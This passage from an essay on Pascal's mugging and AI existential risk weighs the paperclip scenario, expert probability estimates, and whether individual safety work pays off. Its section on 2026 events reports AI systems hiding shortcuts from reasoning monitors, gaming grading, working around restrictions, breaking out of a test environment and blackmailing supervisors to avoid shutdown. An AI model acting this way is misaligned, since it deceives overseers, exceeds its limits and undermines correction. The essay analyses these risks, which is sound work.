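Other work suggests that models can come fairly close to the calculating machine. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and they quite consistently accepted when their estimated chance of success passed a threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to estimate a probability, calculate the expected value of each choice and pick the better one. In one example, the model should pay 50 to avoid a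 20% chance of losing 300, because the expected loss is 60. A model that applied the same instructions to Pascal's figures would hand over the wallet.

Merely mentioning a huge reward has little effect on how accurately language models answer questions. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered five models tips of up to a trillion dollars for correct answers to difficult questions, and threatened to punch them or kick a puppy if they were wrong. Accuracy barely changed overall. The study did not test whether the models would give anything up for the reward.

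For now, ordinary fraud looks like the more pressing danger. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 fraudulent websites and sent AI agents to them with everyday errands such as shopping or booking a rental. The agents took the harmful step, such as making a payment, in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. When asked whether the sites were scams, the same models recognised 88% to 100% of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which took the harmful step in 35% of cases, recognised 98% of the scams when asked. Some agents noticed warning signs during an errand and carried on, at times treating the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed.

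These agents lost money because they failed to act on a large chance of fraud that they could have recognised, not because they gave too much weight to a tiny chance of a vast reward. A one-sentence warning made them harder to deceive, but it also made them less likely to finish their errands on honest websites.

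## Is the paperclip-maximiser scenario improbable enough to dismiss?

Some critics say that people who fear an AI catastrophe reason as Pascal does in Nick Bostrom's dialogue about the mugger, by letting enormous stakes make up for a minute probability. The best-known story of such a catastrophe, in which a machine destroys humanity to make paperclips, invites the comparison because it sounds about as unlikely as the mugger's claim to come from the Seventh Dimension. Bostrom published the paperclip story six years before the dialogue.

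### The story and the claim behind it

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He warns that such a machine need not share human motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later imagines a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. Its top goal becomes making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

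The machine in the paperclip scenario doesn't hate anyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same point. He thought a superintelligent machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through hatred, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using.

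Paperclips are only an example. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the story works because people are very unlikely to give a machine this goal and because the goal has little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. In a variant from LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an AI turns all available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers.

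Someone can therefore give the paperclip story a tiny probability and still take seriously the general claim behind it, that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. Similarly, somebody committed the murder in Largeville, even though it almost certainly wasn't Mortimer Snodgrass.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) supports the general claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone won't give a machine good goals. But this shows only that a dangerous superintelligence is possible. The mugger's powers are also possible, so possibility alone is not a reason to take the scenario more seriously than the mugger's claim.

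In 2003 Bostrom saw no good reason to assign a negligible probability to superintelligence being created within the lifetime of some people then alive. He added that even a small probability would deserve serious consideration, because the consequences would be enormous. This resembles Pascal's mugging, but Bostrom was asking people to think about the prospect, not to hand over money. He even recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could help protect humanity from other dangers.

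### Multiplying the steps

The general claim has four steps:

1. People build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. Its goals differ from theirs in ways that matter.
3. It gains enough power to pursue those goals against their wishes.
4. They fail to stop it.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Someone who gives the four steps 50%, 20%, 20% and 50% gets 1%. To get down to one in 10 quadrillion, the chance Pascal gave the mugger, her probabilities would have to average about 1 in 10,000 per step. A figure that low is hard to defend for the step of building such machines, because several large companies are openly trying to build them.

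Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low an answer if the steps share a cause and the calculation ignores it. Suppose people have built the AI, and each of the other three steps has an even chance when considered separately. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But all three may depend on how well people understand the machines they build. Suppose there is an even chance that people understand them well, and that each step has a probability of 10% if they do and 90% if they don't. Each step still has an even chance overall, but the chance of all three is the average of 0.1% and 72.9%, or 36.5%.

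A sceptic can also make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Twenty steps at 80% each give about 1%, but that figure is too low if several of the steps follow almost automatically from earlier ones.

The chain also describes only one route to disaster. Bostrom worried that the makers of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues, who describe people gradually losing influence as many parts of society each drift away from human control. Neither route requires a machine to seize power, so an estimate of the total risk has to add their probabilities to that of the chain.

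On the other hand, the list may leave out a step that would probably fail. A machine that escaped human control might have no reason to harm anyone, for example because it looked for resources in space instead of on Earth. If something like this spared humanity nine times in ten, an estimate of 1% would fall to 0.1%. People may also answer 50% when they mean they have no idea. Four such answers multiply to about 6%, which could be mistaken for a finding even though it is based on no evidence.

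In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps leading to it are very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, each with a probability of either 1% or 99%, and a person thinks the two values are equally likely and the steps independent. In 15 of the 16 possible combinations, the risk is below 1%, and in the remaining one it is 96%. The risk is therefore probably below 1%, but because she doesn't know which combination is real, her own probability of catastrophe is the average, about 6%. An expected-value calculation should use that average, and her uncertainty is mainly a reason to study the steps.

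### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify such figures. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when such estimates had become prominent in public debate. They write that if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, and that they should do the same for AI.

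Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, knows how often similar drivers have crashed. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these tells us whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The choice of comparison can also determine the answer. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone* notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade, and guesses that the figure for humans is about 1 in 10 million. But no other mammal has tried to build a machine smarter than itself. titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give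 a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to present technology.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate the damage from a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model of technological progress and government. Without past cases or a theory, they argue, a forecaster can only guess. When they read forecasters' explanations from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One example was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

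They also doubt that a good track record would help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show from their overall scores, under a common scoring rule, that the other forecaster is better. This exaggerates the difficulty, because overall scores are insensitive to this kind of error. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, we would already have reason to suspect that her probabilities were too high, since that would happen only about one time in 20 if she were right. Still, a good record on such questions might not show that someone can forecast human extinction, and nobody can collect a record on extinction itself.

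In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) discusses an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. ("P(doom)" is slang for such an estimate.) Harford notes that people usually test a forecast by setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't work for a forecast that everyone will die. He sees more promise in also forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe and learn from.

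Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells the story of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. He still thinks that preventing AI from killing everyone deserves serious discussion.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues for dismissing long-range forecasts held with low confidence. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that when a researcher at an AI company puts the risk at "10%", the public takes this as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting an existential catastrophe.

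Describing probabilities in words also has drawbacks. In Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano speaks of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader might take this to mean 1% and another 30%, and neither could say later whether Christiano had been right.

### What experts estimate

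In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and in September 2026 it published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

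People often misdescribe this result. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the question also covers futures in which people survive without control over their own affairs, and it doesn't specify a time frame.

Other forecasters have answered narrower questions. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers both for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

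| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

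Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. In November 2026 a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

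Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such surveys attract worried people. The effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees gave a median answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, but even if all the rest would have answered zero, the average would still be nearly 2%.

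*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the same question and found a median answer of 10.0%. The models' agreement adds little, because their answers are hardly independent. Language models learn from human writing, which includes reports of these surveys.

Researchers also worry more about other AI risks. Portfolio reports that 46% of respondents to the 2024 survey thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 83% for AI that makes false information easier to spread.

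None of the medians is small enough to be Pascalian. Even the lowest, the superforecasters' 0.38%, is about 38 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. It implies about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, so the case for concern doesn't depend on vast numbers of future people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare appeals to all future lives with Pascal's wager, and Homeland Security Newswire complains that almost any cost seems tolerable once extinction enters the calculation. Both complaints have force against someone who multiplies a minute probability by 10^50 lives, but they are much weaker against someone who accepts a risk of 1% and counts only the living. She still has to ask what a precaution costs and how much it would reduce the risk.

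### Does an unreliable estimate support a low one?

Someone who wants to dismiss the risk must therefore reject the estimates themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to distrust them, but an unreliable estimate of 10% is not evidence that the probability is as low as 0.001%.

When someone makes up a high probability for alien landings, people still give them a very low one, but they have other grounds for doing so, including a long history without any landings. A low estimate for AI also needs its own grounds, and there are some. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes that companies have commercial reasons to make AI controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. Some members of the 2026 expert panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. These are sensible reasons to think that people will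 probably keep control. But to justify an estimate of one in a million, they would have to be almost certain to hold, and the chance that such an argument is mistaken is usually much greater than that.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known sceptics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%. According to TVW, he considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will come to filter the information people receive.

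Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a guess, and that those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. This is a reasonable principle about coercion, and it doesn't depend on the risk being small. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Another reader replied that anyone who can't estimate the risk will also struggle to say what would raise it. The same reader asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

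The mathematician Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high. If mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, he notes, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He uses the 0.1 figure as an illustration and doesn't claim that they can achieve it.

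Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The first consists of objections that occur to people straight away, the next of the standard replies, and so on. He says that until recently he relied on first-layer objections himself, including the objection that an AI would have to *want* things in order to want to kill us. A natural reply is that a chess program can trap its opponent's king without wanting to, just by choosing moves that lead there. Gowers is too uncertain to recommend any view of the risk, but he thinks people who dismiss it should at least know the replies to their objections. He is asking for an inquiry, as Teller did about the atmosphere, and an inquiry can be worthwhile at a far lower probability than a ban.

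### What AI systems did in 2026

We can learn more from events about the individual steps than about the whole chain. Building very capable AI, one of those steps, has become more plausible since the 2022 tournament, whose superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Opinions about timing still depend on how the question is framed. The researchers in the 2024 survey gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for automating every *occupation* at 2098. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, described in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought that superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough.

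Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) bears on whether an AI's goals will match its makers' intentions. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had taught it to hide shortcuts instead of giving them up. Google also found that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. These findings are good evidence that developers can't yet reliably train a system to do just what they intend, but much weaker evidence that a system will acquire a lasting goal of its own, as the paperclip machine does.

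Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also from October 2026, reports that the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a more alarming case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company. TVW also mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down.

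These cases make it more plausible that an AI would overstep its limits while pursuing a goal, but none shows an AI gaining power that people couldn't take back. Anthropic called the impact of Claude's actions minimal and responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, a step that a machine like Bostrom's would have prevented.

However, people did not always notice quickly. In July one Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and *Fortune* reported in October that the police had called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam, but a more capable system could do a great deal of harm in two months.

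Google's tests also produced a result that counts against the scenario. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring, even in situations designed to elicit sabotage. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose a harmless model would always pass, while a dangerous one would pass only when it detected the test, which would be half the time. Passing would then halve the odds that the model is dangerous, which is one bit of evidence. If a dangerous model could detect the test 99 times in 100, passing would barely change the odds.

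## Is one person's effort against a large risk a Pascal's mugging?

Even if AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, an engineer who leaves her job to work on AI safety will probably not change the outcome. A critic can therefore accept the 10% estimate and still say that she is falling for a Pascal's mugging.

People often answer this charge by pointing to how likely the risk is. Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. They said 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a chance of one in a sextillion and then appealed to septillions of future lives. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

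Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, replies that what matters is instead the probability that *you* make the difference. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. He is right about the 50%, but that gives you no reason to pay, because the chance that paying him changes the outcome is still at most one in a bajillion.

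Thornley still denies that work on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He argues that the outcome is undecided and that nearly everyone is within about four introductions of the presidents and company heads who will influence it. This shows that the engineer has a route to influence, but not how much influence she would have, since billions of other people are just as close to these leaders.

### One person or a whole society

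The charge is often about what a government should do, and then the relevant probability is that the *government* makes a difference. If the risk is 10% and good laws would cut it by a tenth, they would lower it by one percentage point, which is far more than the tiny probability in a Pascal's mugging. Brennan's essay, which is largely about this question, compares AI with climate change and the hole in the ozone layer, and argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will kill everyone justifies strict regulation. A high risk is a good answer to this version of the charge, provided that governments can reduce it.

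The engineer needs a further argument. According to *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, each person's low chance of preventing extinction can't mean that nobody should try. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen develops this point against people who ignore improbable states of the world when making decisions. The engineer faces three possible states: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it is avoided whatever she does, or her work determines whether it happens. If she reasons as these people do and the third state is improbable enough, she ignores it.

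Kosonen replies with an example in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many crews each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are three million crews, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance. If they all fire, they have about a 95% chance of saving the Earth. If each crew ignores its own chance and avoids the small burden of firing, the asteroid hits. To avoid this result, a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities has to depend on what other people can do. Kosonen argues that such a rule would also permit work on existential risk, because a whole movement can make a real difference.

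Her reply depends on the small chances adding up. If three million people gave their wallets to Thornley's stranger, their combined chance of success would be barely higher than one person's, because if he is lying to one of them he is lying to all. AI safety is somewhere between the two cases. Researchers who pursue different ideas are like the crews in that their chances add up, but they will all fail together if no technical method can work or if companies ignore their findings.

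### Bostrom's arithmetic

Some arguments do rely on very small reductions in risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. He supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each lives for 100 years, the future could contain

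10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-8, so lowering the risk by that much is worth

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

This is a hundred times a million lives, from a change too small for anyone to notice.

Bostrom considers 10^16 conservative because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his estimate to 10^52 lives. He writes that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives (10^20). His figures multiply to 10^30, but this error of a factor of ten billion doesn't affect his conclusion that reducing existential risk should be the dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He offers this only as a rule of thumb.

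The arithmetic doesn't show that anyone can achieve such a reduction. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the reduction is also much larger than it looks. For all 10^16 lives to be lived, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century alone.

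People today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. If the risk is 20% in every century, avoiding a catastrophe in this one gains about five centuries of human life on average, or five billion lives at the population Bostrom assumes. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth about 50 lives instead of 100 million.

The usual defence is that the danger may be temporary. If someone gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that the risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through this century, the same cut in risk is worth about a million lives. Tarsney (2026) makes this reply in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* and thinks it would be overconfident to give the hypothesis less than about a 0.1% chance. Reflective Altruism criticises this kind of step from "possible" to "not negligible".

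A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thinks critics have this step in mind when they mention Pascal. On this reading, the small probability is the chance of a vast future, and a high risk of early extinction makes that chance even smaller. The criticism is a reasonable objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who counts only people alive today.

### The price of a pint

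In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour has a mugger use Bostrom's figures. The mugger, a stranger in a pub, tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The mugger says that the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 to keep the electricity on at its vaccine plant. If the descendant buys the mugger a pint, the mugger says, the vaccine will be ready in time.

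Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the story about the brewery one chance in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so with 10^16 lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that even if he averts this plague, humanity has a 99% chance of dying out before the billion years are over. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. Pascal buys the pint after the mugger puts this at 200 days, although at the mugger's own figure of 20,000 days in a life it is 2,000.

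This mugger claims no magical powers, and he takes his large number from published research. He multiplies the same way Bostrom does, but Bostrom assumes a reduction in risk and works out its value, while Pascal gets his probability by guessing how far to believe a stranger who chose the story and wants a pint. If Pascal had guessed one in a trillion for each part, the pint would have been worth about a sixth of a second of life. Someone who uses Bostrom's arithmetic to choose a career is in much the same position as Pascal if she has no better way to estimate her effect on the risk.

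As Pascal leaves, the mugger warns him that the future of humanity will mug him every waking moment from now on. The road to one supermarket passes an important diplomatic building, where Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal counters with a story of his own, in which that shop's calming blue packaging, unlike its rival's fierce orange, might stop a future leader from making a rash decision. The mugger is impressed but points out that the two stories are unlikely to balance *exactly*, and with so many lives at stake, the slightest difference determines where Pascal should shop. He would have to spend his life working out which of his actions is least likely to end humanity.

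### Voting

Voters act on small chances too. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the probability that the state would be necessary for victory by the probability that its vote would be tied in that case. The average chance was 1 in 60 million, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter.

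*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) discusses a simple lower bound, proposed by Toby Ord, on the chance that one vote decides an election. The bound applies to elections decided by a plain majority and assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. If there are n voters and the underdog has a probability q of winning, the chance of casting a decisive vote is at least about 2q/n. With 10 million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, this is 1 in 25 million. The number of people who benefit from a better government grows with n, so the expected benefit of a vote depends little on the size of the country. If the better candidate is worth $100 to the average citizen, a vote in an evenly matched election has an expected value to the public of about $100.

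In *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* (2012), Wiblin puts the chance that a volunteer swings a presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guesses that a talented person who devotes her life to averting a global catastrophe has a chance of success only ten or a hundred times lower, with a far larger payoff. He sees no probability between the two below which we should stop using expected value. A cut-off might also mean that one person should reject a project that a group of 100 should pursue.

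Kokotajlo (2018) similarly finds it hard to condemn such projects without also condemning seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors, but thinks it would be just as naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

The comparison has limits. Voting takes an hour or so, while the engineer is giving up a career, and many people vote for reasons unrelated to deciding the result. Everyone also knows how a vote could make the difference. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed that forecasting models can use election data to estimate the chance of a decisive vote, even if no such vote has ever occurred. Nobody has comparable data connecting safety research to humanity's survival. A commenter on *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* thinks this is the important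 difference. He argues that a chance of any size can be worth acting on if a well-understood model supports it, while a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Elections also provide feedback. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Norm Coleman led by 215 votes after the first count, but Al Franken eventually won by 312 out of about 2.8 million. Franken's volunteers could see how close they had come to losing. If no AI catastrophe happens, the engineer may never find out whether her work helped prevent one.

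Finally, a voter may be wrong about which candidate is better, but her vote always helps the one she chose. The engineer, however, may increase the risk she wants to reduce, for example by making a dangerous system useful enough to sell. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* says that some work in the field will probably do net harm and that people disagree about whose. If the engineer has 10 chances in a million of averting a catastrophe and 9 in a million of causing one, she lowers the overall risk by one in a million, and a small error in either figure could mean that she raises it.

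### What one career might achieve

Wiblin guesses that a talented person has between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. If success would save all eight billion people now alive, her career would save between 8 and 8,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* also avoids relying on astronomical populations. In its pessimistic estimate, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and together have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%. This comes to about one life saved per researcher per year, slightly less than the 1.2 lives that someone could save, by the post's estimate, by giving £3,000 a year to an effective charity. In the middle estimate, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%, which comes to about 25,000 lives per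 researcher per year. The author admits that the possible errors are gigantic. The calculations also treat a 1% cut as a full percentage point. If the risk is 10% and the researchers cut it by a hundredth, to 9.9%, the results are ten times too high.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* offers another model, which it describes as extremely naive. The model assumes a risk above 20%, and one more career would lower that risk by 49 in a million. The result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field, since each newcomer adds less than the one before.

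The estimates of one researcher's chance in these two posts range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 20,000. Even the lowest is 100 million times the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger. But at the low end, the engineer would do about as much good by keeping her job and donating a modest part of her salary.

### Long shots in charitable giving

Tarsney considers the same choice for donors. GiveWell estimates that a vitamin A supplement programme saves a life for about $3,500. Whether a more ambitious project is better depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as the goal grows. Saving 100 million people is a million times better than saving 100, so it has a higher expected value if it is less than a million times harder.

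A few people seem to have done good on this scale. By one estimate, Norman Borlaug's work on crops saved more than a billion people from starvation. Viktor Zhdanov helped bring about the campaign that eradicated smallpox, a disease that killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Tarsney treats such cases as limited evidence that huge successes are rare but not astronomically rare. The evidence is weak because nobody keeps a list of the people who tried something equally ambitious and failed.

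He uses deliberately cautious figures for extinction. He assumes that the risk by 2100 is 1%, that engineered diseases account for a tenth of it, and that $250 billion would reduce the risk from those diseases by 1%. Each dollar then lowers the risk of extinction by 4 in 10^17. If 10^17 lives are at stake, a dollar saves four lives on average, so the long shot is thousands of times better than the vitamins even on these figures.

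Thorstad examines the same $250 billion plan and reaches a very different result. He assumes that the money lowers the risk only in this century and that the risk from all causes is 20% in every century. Depending on how likely engineered diseases are to cause extinction, the plan then costs between $250 and $3.1 million per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. The results differ mainly because the two calculations use different estimates of how long humanity will last.

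Tarsney also argues that donors don't have to maximise expected value to prefer the long shot, because enough uncertainty about how good the rest of the world is can make the long shot stochastically dominant. Suppose the middle half of a donor's estimates for the value of the rest of the world spans 100 trillion lives. A long shot that costs as much as saving one life then dominates if its chance of securing a vast future is above roughly one in 100 trillion.

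On the cautious figures above, the chance that $3,500 prevents extinction is about 1.4 in 10^13. Tarsney divides this by 100 because humanity might survive without achieving very much, which brings it below the limit. A more optimistic estimate, that $100 billion could lower the risk by a full percentage point, gives a result well above the limit. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour the long shot. This conclusion applies only to donors who care about the total value of the world and whose uncertainty about it has fat enough tails.

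The limit does rule out some of the strangest demands. At any moment, you might have a new disease that causes you no symptoms but could end humanity. With 10^52 lives at stake, someone who maximises expected value might have to avoid restaurants for ever and wear protective equipment to work. Tarsney points out that these precautions reduce the risk too little, given the sacrifice they require, to be dominant.

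But the same limit doesn't clearly protect Balfour's Pascal. If £2 given to a good charity saves about 0.0008 lives, the limit for a £2 long shot is about 0.8 in 10^17. By his own figures, the pint has a 1 in 10^17 chance of securing the whole future, which is just above that limit, so his best defence is to doubt the figures.

### Why speculative projects disappoint

Brennan gives donors a general reason for such doubt, the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. Estimates for more speculative projects can have larger errors, so those projects will predictably fall further short of their estimates. Brennan adds that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, someone who always chooses non-speculative projects does better than someone who sometimes chooses a speculative one, no matter how much better the speculative project looks.

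Suppose a donor can fund either a well-measured project that saves 10 lives or one of 100 speculative projects. Each speculative project would save 5 lives, but her estimates of them have a standard deviation of 10. The one with the highest estimate will seem to save about 30 lives, but she will save only 5 by choosing it. Karnofsky's adjustment was meant to correct this kind of mistake.

The result changes if the speculative projects really differ in value. Suppose their true values also have a standard deviation of 10, around the same average of 5. The best-looking project then seems to save about 40 lives but actually saves about 23 on average, which is still more than twice as many as the safe one. So Brennan's advice is right only if the estimates contain little information about which speculative projects are best.

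Tarsney notes that uncertainty can also raise an expected value. If someone's best guess is that the future will contain 10^16 lives, but she thinks 10^15 and 10^17 equally likely, the average is about 5 × 10^16, five times her best guess. This is compatible with Brennan's argument, which is about choosing the highest of many estimates rather than averaging over one uncertain quantity. A donor who reads a hundred appeals and picks the most impressive has to allow for both effects. To know how much disappointment to expect, she would need to see how earlier speculative projects turned out, and projects to prevent extinction have no such record.
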